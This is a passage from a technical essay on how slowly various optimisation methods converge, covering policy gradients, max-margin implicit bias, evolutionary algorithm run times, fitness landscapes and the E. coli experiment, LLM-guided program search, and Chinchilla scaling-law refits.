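A softmax policy keeps a score for every action in every state and chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. The policy gradient method moves the scores in the direction that raises expected total reward fastest. Each score changes in proportion to the action's current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average. Each update therefore barely raises the score of an excellent action that the policy almost never takes.

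Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that the policy gradient method converges to the optimal policy. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, exact gradients, small enough steps, and training episodes that can start in any state. The proof is difficult because any policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action in each state has a gradient close to zero, whether those actions are good or bad. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the time to converge grows exponentially with some quantities, such as the number of states.

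A problem with one state and two actions already shows why it can be slow. Let one action earn a reward of 1 and the other 0, and let $p$ be the probability of the rewarded action, so that the expected reward is also $p$. The slope is $p(1-p)$ for the score of the rewarded action and $-p(1-p)$ for the other. If training follows these slopes continuously, the gap between the scores widens at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. A small change in the gap changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

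$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2$$

Integrating from a starting probability $p_0$ up to one half gives the time required:

$$t = \frac{1}{2p_0} + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{1}{2(1-p_0)}$$

When $p_0$ is small, the first term dominates. Training takes about 500,000 time units if $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ and about 500 billion if $p_0 = 10^{-12}$. One step of size 1 covers roughly one time unit.

Nobody would deliberately start a policy at $10^{-12}$, but training can push a good action's probability down before it pushes it up. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem on which the method is extremely slow even though every action starts out equally likely. In their setting, a reward that arrives $k$ steps later counts for only $\gamma^k$ as much, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The policy therefore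 looks ahead about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, a number called the effective horizon. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and a step size of $\eta$, the method needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07, when each single reward lies between −1 and 1. The bound is doubly exponential in the effective horizon. Lengthening the horizon by $1/c_2$ squares the power of $|\mathcal{S}|$. Li and colleagues do not give values for the positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so nobody can read a step count for a particular problem from the formula.

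The delay comes from a chain of states in which learning at one state depends on what the policy has learned at earlier ones. A state's best action can have a negative advantage until those earlier states improve, and until then the updates lower its probability. The longer this lasts, the further that probability has to recover. Poor exploration and noisy data don't explain the delay, because the gradients are exact, no state has more than three actions, and episodes start in every state equally often. Li and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the number of steps needed to learn at one state is at least the number needed two places earlier in the chain, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring the constant, if one state took $10^6$ steps, the state two places later would take at least $10^9$, the state four places later about $3 \times 10^{13}$, and the state six places later about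 $2 \times 10^{20}$.

### Updates that remove the slowness

Several changes to the update avoid this problem, and Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, survey their guarantees. Their effects differ greatly in the two-action case. The table gives the time that the rewarded action needs to reach a probability of one half, with a weight of 0.01 on each added term:

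| Update | From $10^{-6}$ | From $10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax policy gradient | 500,000 | $5 \times 10^{11}$ |
| With an entropy bonus | 440,000 | $3.9 \times 10^{11}$ |
| With a log barrier | 860 | 2,200 |
| Natural policy gradient | 14 | 28 |

A log barrier adds a multiple of the average log-probability of all actions to the objective. This term falls without limit as any probability approaches zero, and its upward push on a rare action's score does not shrink with the action's probability. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the barrier reduces the number of steps to a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the effective horizon and the inverse of the allowed error, as long as the training starts cover the states that an optimal policy visits. The barrier also shifts the optimum slightly, so in the two-action case the policy settles at a probability of 0.995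 for the rewarded action instead of 1.

The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that each score moves in proportion to the advantage alone, without the factor for the action's probability. From a uniform start, its shortfall after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{\ln|\mathcal{A}|}{\eta} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The number of states does not appear. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the step size is large, about 10,000 steps guarantee a policy within 1 of the optimum, on a scale that runs up to 100. Li and colleagues note that proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method, builds on the natural policy gradient, so their lower bound does not apply to it directly.

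An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Cen and Chi report that adding one to the natural policy gradient shifts the optimum slightly and makes the remaining error shrink by at least a fixed fraction at every step. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) concerns the same kind of convergence for the plain gradient with an entropy bonus, in problems that go beyond a finite table of states. However, the fixed fraction can be tiny. The plain gradient multiplies the push from both the reward and the entropy bonus by the action's probability, which is why the bonus saves so little time in the table.

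All these figures assume exact gradients. A policy that learns from samples and takes the rewarded action with probability $10^{-12}$ needs a trillion attempts, on average, to get the reward once. The natural policy gradient makes better use of that reward but does not reduce the average number of attempts needed to get it.

Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of states in which a policy that acts at random has an exponentially small chance of reaching the goal. Their policy stores its action probabilities directly and gives the right action a probability below one quarter in every state. When the chain's length parameter is 1,000, the exact gradient is smaller than $10^{-119}$, although the policy's value is at least 125 below the optimum. Exploration algorithms can solve the same chain with a polynomial number of samples.

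### The slow turn towards the widest margin

Linear classifiers trained on separable data reach a low loss quickly, but their weights take far longer to approach the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues show that the weights after $t$ steps have the form

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\ln t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the maximum-margin direction and, for almost all datasets, the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded. The logarithm arises because each example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. Weights that grow like $\ln t$ make the pull of the nearest examples fall like $1/t$, which is exactly the speed at which $\ln t$ grows. More distant examples soon have almost no influence.

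The remainder persists and only becomes small relative to the growing first term, so the error in the direction falls no faster than $1/\ln t$. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps.

Changing the optimiser can change both how fast training converges and what it converges to, even when the objective stays the same. Soudry and colleagues cite a variant of gradient descent that rescales the gradient and reduces the error at a rate of $\ln t/\sqrt{t}$ for the exponential loss. Ignoring constants, it would reach an error of 0.01 after about two million steps, where ordinary gradient descent needs about $10^{43}$. When they trained a classifier with Adam for two million passes through the data, its weights did not converge to the same maximum-margin direction.

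Being far from the limit may cost little. Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and measured its performance on separate validation images:

| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
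| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The last 3,600 epochs lowered the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points. Over the run, the validation loss more than doubled even though the network classified more images correctly. This happened because larger weights make its predictions more confident, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against stopping when the training loss levels off or the validation loss rises, and recommend watching the validation error instead.

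Their theorem covers deep networks only in special cases. *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2026) proves that the direction of the weights converges for a much wider class of networks, even when the weights grow without bound. This result concerns gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It requires activation and loss functions that are continuously differentiable and "definable", a technical condition that many functions used in deep learning meet but the sine function does not.

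Do and colleagues also show that the total angle through which the weights turn is finite. This gives no rate of convergence, because the last part of the turn can take arbitrarily long. For example, if the angle's distance from its limit at time $t$ is $1/\ln\ln t$, the total turn is finite, but the angle does not come within 0.1 of its limit until $t$ has more than 9,500 digits. The theorem also does not identify the limiting direction, so it does not establish what kind of classifier the network is approaching.

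### Grokking and flat curves

Sometimes a network fits all its training examples early but only starts getting test examples right much later. Power and colleagues named this grokking in 2022, after observing it in small networks trained on tables of arithmetic operations. Soudry and colleagues' theorem helps explain why a classifier can keep improving after its training error reaches zero. But the theorem describes slow change, like the fall in test error from 9.1% to 8.9% on CIFAR-10, and does not explain a sudden jump.

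The two-action policy does produce a sudden jump, but in reward rather than test accuracy. The expected reward starts at $10^{-6}$, stays below 0.01 for about 499,960 time units, and then climbs to 0.5 in the next 54. At 400,000 units it is still 0.000005, and a developer looking at the curve would see no reason to continue training.

We therefore cannot tell from a plateau alone whether a run has reached its limit or a jump is still to come. The shop's loss curve was equally flat near a reading of zero minutes, and no jump would ever have followed.

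## Evolutionary search: certain success and expected waiting time

The shop's gradient descent could never have left its plateau at a reading of zero, but the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm leaves every plateau short of the optimum if it runs long enough, because a single mutation can turn any string of bits into any other. The short proof also bounds the waiting time, but the bound is far too large to be useful.

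### One mutation can reach every string

At each step, the algorithm copies its current string $x$ of $n$ bits, flips each bit of the copy with probability $1/n$, and replaces $x$ with the copy if the copy's fitness is no worse. On average, one bit flips per copy. Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, calculate that about 37% of copies have no flipped bit, 37% have one and 18% have two. Larger changes quickly become rare but remain possible. Randomised local search flips exactly one bit each time, so it gets stuck at local optima.

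Suppose $x$ differs from the optimum in $d$ bits. Mutation produces the optimum if it flips those $d$ bits and no others, which has a probability of

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{d}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-d} \ge n^{-n}$$

because each of the $n$ factors is at least $1/n$ when $n$ is 2 or more. This holds at every step, whatever happened before. The probability that the search has not found the optimum after $t$ steps is therefore at most $(1-n^{-n})^t$, which goes to zero. The algorithm therefore finds the optimum with probability one, and it never moves to anything worse afterwards. Adding up the same probabilities bounds the expected waiting time $T$:

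$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-n^{-n})^t = n^n$$

For 100 bits, $n^n$ is $10^{200}$. There are only about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ such strings, so a program that guessed at random and remembered the best string would need about $10^{30}$ guesses on average to find the optimum. Random guessing also succeeds with probability one, so this guarantee does not show that evolutionary search is any better. The proof shows that the (1+1) algorithm is "correct" in Lehre and Oliveto's sense, meaning that it visits the optimum of any problem in finite time. It does not show that the algorithm is efficient, which would require that time to grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

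The $n^n$ bound cannot be improved for all functions, because trap functions attain it, as Doerr (2021) notes in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*. In a simple trap function, a string's fitness is its number of 0-bits, except that the string of all 1-bits has the highest fitness. Selection leads the search to the string of all 0-bits, and every bit must then flip at once to reach the optimum. Doerr also cites a result showing that randomly varying the mutation rate, so that large changes are less rare, reduces the worst-case time to about $2^n$ multiplied by a power of $n$.

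### Losing the optimum and finding it again

Convergence also depends on rejecting worse strings, because a search that can discard its best string may find the optimum and then lose it. Classic genetic algorithms keep a population of strings. In each generation they recombine some strings, mutate the results and draw the next population at random, with fitter strings more likely to be drawn. Rudolph's *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994) proves that such an algorithm never converges to the global optimum.

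Mutation can turn any population into any other within one generation, so in the long run every possible population keeps a positive probability, including those that do not contain the optimum. The probability that the current population contains the optimum therefore settles below one. If the population loses the optimum with probability 1% per generation and finds it again with probability 0.1%, it contains the optimum in only about 9% of generations in the long run.

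Rudolph shows that the algorithm converges if it stores a copy of the best string found so far. The copy need not take part in the search, so the algorithm can explore exactly the same strings as before. *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* extends the negative result to several common ways of rescaling fitness before selection. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) states more generally that a search converges to the global optimum if its variation can reach every point and it always keeps the best point found. It adds that no finite number of generations guarantees the optimum.

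The chance of reaching the optimum at each step must also not shrink too fast. If it is $1/(t+1)^2$ at step $t$, half of all runs never find the optimum, although the chance is always positive. The (1+1) algorithm avoids this problem because its chance is at least $n^{-n}$ at every step.

A genetic algorithm without a stored copy settles into a stable distribution over populations, but this may also take too long to matter. Vitányi's *A Discipline of Evolutionary Programming* gives the example of a population with two members, each of type 0 or type 1. Random draws soon leave two members of the same type, and only a rare mutation changes this. If that mutation has a four-in-a-million chance of occurring each generation, one type persists for 250,000 generations on average. Averaged over all possible runs, the population is always half 0 and half 1, but a typical run of a thousand generations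 spends nearly all its time with a single type.

### Expected waiting times for 100 bits

Run-time analysis replaces the question of whether a search succeeds with the question of how many fitness evaluations it needs. OneMax, which counts the 1-bits, is the easiest case. When $m$ bits are still wrong, the chance of flipping exactly one of them and nothing else is at least $m/(en)$, so the next improvement takes at most $en/m$ steps on average. Adding up the waits for $m = 1, 2, \ldots, n$ gives

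$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le en\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots+\tfrac1n\right)$$

which is about 1,410 steps for 100 bits. Sudholt (2018), in *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time*, calls this the fitness-level method. The largest term of the exact answer is $en\ln n$, or about 1,250. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, work out the smaller terms, which bring the expected number down to about 1,070. A random start already has about half its bits right, which saves some of the time. The last wrong bit alone takes about 270 steps. Hwang and colleagues also derive the limiting distribution of the waiting time, according to which roughly 2% of runs would need more than 2,000 steps.

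In a Jump function, fitness rises with the number of 1-bits until only a few are missing, then stays low until the optimum. With 100 bits and a gap of 5, the search soon reaches a string with 95 1-bits and must then flip only the five remaining 0-bits in a single step. The probability of this is about $3.8 \times 10^{-11}$ per step, so the expected wait is about 26 billion steps. For strings of $n$ bits and a gap of $k$, the expected time grows like $n^k$.

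The needle-in-a-haystack function gives every string except the optimum a fitness of zero. Doerr reports an expected time of about $1.58 \times 2^n$ evaluations. This is 58% more than random guessing takes, because more than a third of the algorithm's mutations return the string unchanged and waste an evaluation.

| Function, 100 bits | Expected evaluations | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
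| OneMax | 1,070 | 1 millisecond |
| Jump, gap of 5 | $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 7 hours |
| Jump, gap of 10 | $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ | 8 million years |
| Needle in a haystack | $2 \times 10^{30}$ | $6 \times 10^{16}$ years |
| Trap | $10^{200}$ | $3 \times 10^{186}$ years |

The convergence theorem applies equally to all five functions. Sudholt proves that, for algorithms that use only mutation at the usual rate, no function with a single optimum is easier than OneMax. About a thousand evaluations is therefore close to the minimum for a 100-bit problem of this kind, but that figure can't be used to estimate how many an unfamiliar problem will need.

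### A scheduling problem and a search that gets stuck forever

Theorists invented these functions for analysis, but extreme waiting times also occur in minimum makespan scheduling, a standard practical problem. The task is to divide jobs among machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. With two machines, one bit per job can record which machine gets it. Suppose five jobs take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours. If one machine has a 3-hour job and two 2-hour jobs, it finishes after 7 hours, and the other finishes after 5. Moving any single job leaves the overall finishing time at 7 hours or makes it later. Swapping the 3-hour job on the first machine with the 2-hour job on the second makes both machines finish after 6 hours.

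Doerr cites a 2005 result by Witt that the (1+1) algorithm needs an expected $n^{\Theta(n)}$ steps on this problem in the worst case, where the exponent grows in proportion to $n$. Flipping $k$ particular bits at once takes on the order of $n^k$ steps, so in such cases the number of jobs that have to move together grows in proportion to the total number of jobs. Most schedules may be much easier to improve than these hardest instances.

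In other problems, even eventual success is not guaranteed. *Theoretical Analyses of Evolutionary Algorithms on Time-Linkage OneMax with General Weights* (Zheng and Yao, 2023) studies problems where earlier decisions affect later fitness, as when a delivery firm's service today affects how many orders it gets tomorrow. In the simplest version, the fitness is the number of 1-bits in the current string, minus $n$ if the first bit of the previously accepted string was 1. The optimum is a string of only 1-bits that follows a string starting with 0.

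Suppose the search accepts a string that starts with 1 after one that started with 0. The accepted string's fitness is at least 1. The penalty of $n$ applies to every later candidate, so each has fitness at most 0 and the algorithm rejects it. Unless the accepted string is the optimum, the search never reaches the optimum. The earlier proof does not apply because mutation can change only the current string, while the optimum also depends on the previous one.

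Zheng and Yao report an earlier theorem that the probability of getting stuck approaches one as $n$ grows. The theorem's explicit lower bound on this probability is negative, and so uninformative, at $n = 100$, but it exceeds 91% at $n = 100{,}000$. They also report that algorithms that sometimes accept a worse string reach this optimum with probability one. Keeping the best string causes the failure here, although Rudolph's genetic algorithm failed to converge because it did not keep its best string.

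### Natural selection on a fixed landscape

Biologists also describe evolution as a search. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype, and a local peak is a genotype that no single mutation improves. According to *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019), biologists assumed for more than 80 years that a typical population quickly reaches a local peak if the landscape stays fixed. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, argues that the assumption holds only on easy landscapes. On hard ones, evolution cannot find even a local peak in feasible time.

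The difference depends on epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Without epistasis, each of $n$ sites has a preferred value, and a climb takes at most $n$ beneficial mutations. With it, a climb can be far longer. Suppose the eight genotypes with three sites, in order of rising fitness, are 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100. Each differs from the next at one site, so a population can climb through all eight. A similar path for $n$ sites passes through $2^n$ genotypes. But a population at 000 can also mutate directly to the peak at 100. A landscape that is hard for every kind of uphill search cannot have such shortcuts.

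*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), an early statement of the argument, proves that some landscapes have no such shortcuts. In a common model where the effect of each site depends on two others, every uphill path from some genotypes is exponentially long. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, prove the same for a much simpler pattern of interactions, a chain of eight-variable blocks, each linked only to its neighbours. Every uphill path from one particular start is exponentially long. If each block doubles the path length, 400 variables are enough for about $10^{15}$ steps.

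A population may take a long time to reach a peak even when a short path exists. The 2013 paper describes landscapes with a single peak that every genotype could reach in fewer than $n$ beneficial mutations, where $n$ is the number of sites. A population that takes beneficial mutations as they arise can still need a number of steps exponential in the cube root of $n$. Ignoring constants, this would be about 22,000 steps for 1,000 sites and more than $10^{43}$ for a million.

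The theorems about uphill paths concern populations that accept only beneficial mutations, one at a time. A real population may carry several mutations at once or accept a harmful one that later proves useful. The 2013 paper also claims more broadly that no evolutionary process can reach a local peak on all such landscapes in polynomial time. This claim depends on the unproven assumption that certain problems of finding local optima have no efficient algorithm. Kaznatcheev and Volgering report that most researchers believe this assumption.

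A stronger objection is that proving that hard landscapes exist does not show that organisms evolve on them. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) finds exponential search times on many theoretical landscapes, even where selection favours the right direction over a wide area. But *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs*, a study of drug resistance, describes a class of landscapes where an uphill path leads from the original strain to every peak whenever fitter mutants exist. A population may still miss the highest peak, and the existence of a path does not show how long the population would take to follow it. Kaznatcheev proposes candidates for hard landscapes in nature but treats how common they are as an open empirical question.

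### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

The longest direct test of evolution in a constant environment is an experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move one hundredth of each culture into fresh medium with a limited amount of glucose, and the bacteria regrow for about 6.6 generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later grow evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestors. They define relative fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates in that competition.

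Wiser and co-authors compared two formulas for the first 50,000 generations in 2013. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted versions, with $t$ in generations:

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = (1+0.00515\,t)^{0.0950}$$

The first is a hyperbola with a ceiling at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness, and the second is a power law, which has no ceiling. Both describe steadily slowing improvement, but the power law fitted better. When Wiser and co-authors fitted both curves to only the early data, the hyperbola underestimated the later gains and the power law predicted them accurately.

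Lenski and colleagues then tested both formulas with more than 1,100 new competitions on samples from generations 40,000 to 60,000:

| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000–60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000–60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

All nine populations tested had improved. The other three of the twelve were unsuitable for the standard tests, one because it had evolved to feed on citrate in the medium. The observed gain was almost four times what the hyperbola predicted. It also exceeded the power law's prediction, by a margin that Lenski and colleagues call marginally significant. The expected slowdown between the two halves did not appear, though it would have been too small to detect reliably.

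The power law has no ceiling, but it implies very long waits. According to the fitted formula, the bacteria reach twice their ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers. Reaching three times the ancestor's fitness takes 20 million generations, or about 8,500 years. Lenski and colleagues note that even after millions of generations, the predicted growth rates remain within the range that some bacteria have today. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model that produces a power law from two known effects. Lineages with different beneficial mutations compete with each other, and each new mutation helps less when the bacteria are already fit.

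These results rule out one particular curve with a ceiling, but a curve that approaches a higher ceiling more slowly could also fit the data from 60,000 generations. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* found that the power law was the most probable of several models for yeast populations that had evolved for about 500 generations, but the data did not rule out any of the other models, including one in which fitness levels off.

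Whether fitness can rise forever also depends partly on how researchers measure it. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that measuring the advantage per generation or per daily growth cycle can rank the same mutants differently. The *E. coli* experiment uses the per-generation measure, which divides the evolved strain's logarithmic growth by the ancestor's, while the per-cycle measure subtracts the ancestor's from the evolved strain's. Suppose equal amounts of evolved and ancestral bacteria together grow a hundredfold in a day. The evolved bacteria can then multiply at most 200 times, so the difference cannot exceed $\ln 200$, or about 5.3, unless the ancestor dies off. The ratio has no such limit, because its denominator, the ancestor's logarithmic growth, can be arbitrarily close to zero.

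The experiment undermines the older assumption that a population in a constant environment soon runs out of improvements, but it does not show that the bacteria are on a hard landscape in Kaznatcheev's sense. The *E. coli* genome has more than four million sites, so even without epistasis a population could keep climbing for far longer than 60,000 generations.

### Evolution strategies for language models

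Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy for language models differs from the (1+1) algorithm in that it never keeps the best copy. Each update moves the weights $w$ in the direction

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(w+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $R$ is the reward, $N$ is the number of noisy copies and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight. On average, $\hat g$ is the gradient of a smoothed reward, which is the reward averaged over random noise around $w$. The method is therefore a form of stochastic gradient ascent, and the theorems for noisy gradients can cover it if their conditions hold. They then guarantee a nearly stationary point of the smoothed reward, not a global optimum.

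The guarantee is also extremely weak for a large model. If the reward is roughly linear near $w$, the squared length of the noise in $\hat g$ is about $d/N$ times that of the true gradient, where $d$ is the number of weights and $N$ is the number of copies per step. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, so with a billion weights the ratio is about 33 million. The standard proof would then require steps about 33 million times shorter than with exact gradients.

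Even so, Qiu and colleagues report that their method outperformed two standard reinforcement learning methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. This may be because the reward depends on relatively few directions in the space of weights, so that noise in the others does little harm. If only 100 directions mattered, the effective ratio would be about 3 instead of 33 million. The convergence theorems do not establish that few directions matter, so the evidence for the method comes from its measured results.

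### Program search guided by a language model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs instead of weights. A language model proposes changes based on earlier programs and their scores, an automatic evaluator scores the new programs, and a database stores promising ones for later prompts. One of the programs found a method for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied recursively.

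The budgets are small by the standards of run-time theory. According to its developers, AlphaEvolve can succeed with thousands of samples from the language model, whereas FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor, used millions. ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that Sakana AI released in September 2025, needed about 150 candidate programs to improve slightly on AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles in a square.

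The general convergence theorem could apply to such a search if the system permanently keeps the best program it has found, and if every program up to some maximum length has at least a fixed positive probability of appearing at each step. A language model that samples from its full distribution can meet the second condition because it gives every possible piece of text some probability. However, many sampling settings exclude the least likely pieces, which may make the best program impossible to generate.

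Where the theorem does apply, its waiting time is again too long to be useful. Suppose the best program is 500 pieces of text long and the model gives each correct piece a probability of one half. The model would write the whole program about once in $3 \times 10^{150}$ attempts. A search that succeeds after a few thousand samples must pass through intermediate programs that score better and better, as on OneMax, and the theorem does not show that such a sequence exists.

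Noisy evaluations can also mislead the search, because the database may keep a program that scored well by luck. The matrix method avoids this problem because anyone can check it exactly with algebra. That check confirms that 48 multiplications are enough, but it does not show whether 47 would be.

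## How far short of convergence language-model pre-training stops

Developers usually decide how long to pre-train a language model before they start. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. The loss at each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training lowers the average loss. Developers plan to stop well before this average reaches its limit. With a fixed budget, a larger model that stops early can predict text better than a smaller one that trains for longer.

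### Why stopping early is efficient

A training run takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights, which this literature calls parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens. Doubling the size of the model therefore costs as much as doubling the data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the loss after $S$ steps with a sum of two terms:

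$$L = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

Here $N_c$ and $S_c$ are constants. The first term is the loss at which a model with $N$ parameters would converge, and the second is the extra loss that remains after $S$ steps. Each further step removes less of that extra loss, until the same compute would lower the loss more if it were spent on a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that this happens when the loss is still about 10% above its converged value, whatever the budget. They compared this with stopping at 2% above, their estimate of common practice. Stopping at 10% reaches the same loss with 65% less compute, because the model is 2.7 times as large but is trained for 7.7 times fewer updates.

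Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, agreed that efficient runs stop early but divided the compute differently. Under Kaplan's exponents, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as many tokens. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and tokens should both grow tenfold. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

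### The formula applied to Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the final loss:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Their published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla, $N^{\alpha}$ is about 4,870 and $D^{\beta}$ about 2,520, so the formula gives

$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94$$

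A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. Without the 0.16 that comes from finite data, the probability would be about 17%. Halving that 0.16 would take about 12 times as much data ($2^{1/0.28}$), or nearly 17 trillion tokens for Chinchilla. Halving it again would take about 200 trillion.

These constants turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the original data points off a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their constants matched the points much better, partly because Hoffmann and co-authors had rounded theirs, and partly because the optimiser used for the original fit had stopped before it converged. Hoffmann and co-authors had averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the objective hundreds of times smaller and triggered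 the optimiser's stopping rule. They had also reported a confidence interval so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The new fit has $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. Under this fit, Chinchilla's size term stays at 0.08, but its data term falls from 0.16 to 0.075. Halving the data term takes 6.7 times as much data, instead of 12 times. Chinchilla's loss is about 4% above the limit for a model of its size, compared with 9% under the published constants.

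The refitted formula also shows why 20 tokens per parameter is efficient. Making Chinchilla 1% larger and giving it 1% more data cost the same, and each would lower the loss by about 0.00028. Moving compute from one to the other therefore gains almost nothing. The table shows what the formula predicts if the same compute goes to models of other sizes:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Sum of both |
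|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.214 |

The smallest model comes closest to the limit for its size, but its loss is the highest of the three.

### What the terms leave out

In the formula, $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which still cannot know exactly what a writer will put next. Hoffmann and colleagues define the size term as the difference in loss between that predictor and the best possible network with $N$ parameters. They define the data term as the difference in loss between that best network and the one that training produced, with both losses measured on the full distribution of text.

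The fit does not measure either gap directly, because nobody has found the best network of any realistic size. It extrapolates from runs that all used similar training methods, so $E + A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss those methods would approach with unlimited data. Neither the size term nor the data term shows how far a network is from its best possible weights. If the methods always stalled at poor weights, the shortfall would end up in $E$ and the size term, and the data term would still go to zero. The shop's system stalled this way when it started at $u = -0.5$. A curve fitted to its loss would level off at 150 and show almost no remaining gap, although the global minimum is 6.

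The data term also combines estimation error with optimisation error. Most large runs use each passage about once, so more data also means more steps, and the formula cannot separate the two effects. The formula also assumes fresh text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that it fits poorly when models make many passes over a limited dataset.

### Tokens per parameter in later models

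Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The first three rows of the table use figures from Hoffmann and colleagues. The next two come from *training tokens per parameter*, a dataset by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The last four come from *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
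|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 |
| Qwen2-72B | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 96 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.3 billion | 4.05 trillion | 555 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | 15 trillion | 1,870 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
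| OLMo 2 1B | 1.5 billion | 4.05 trillion | 2,740 |

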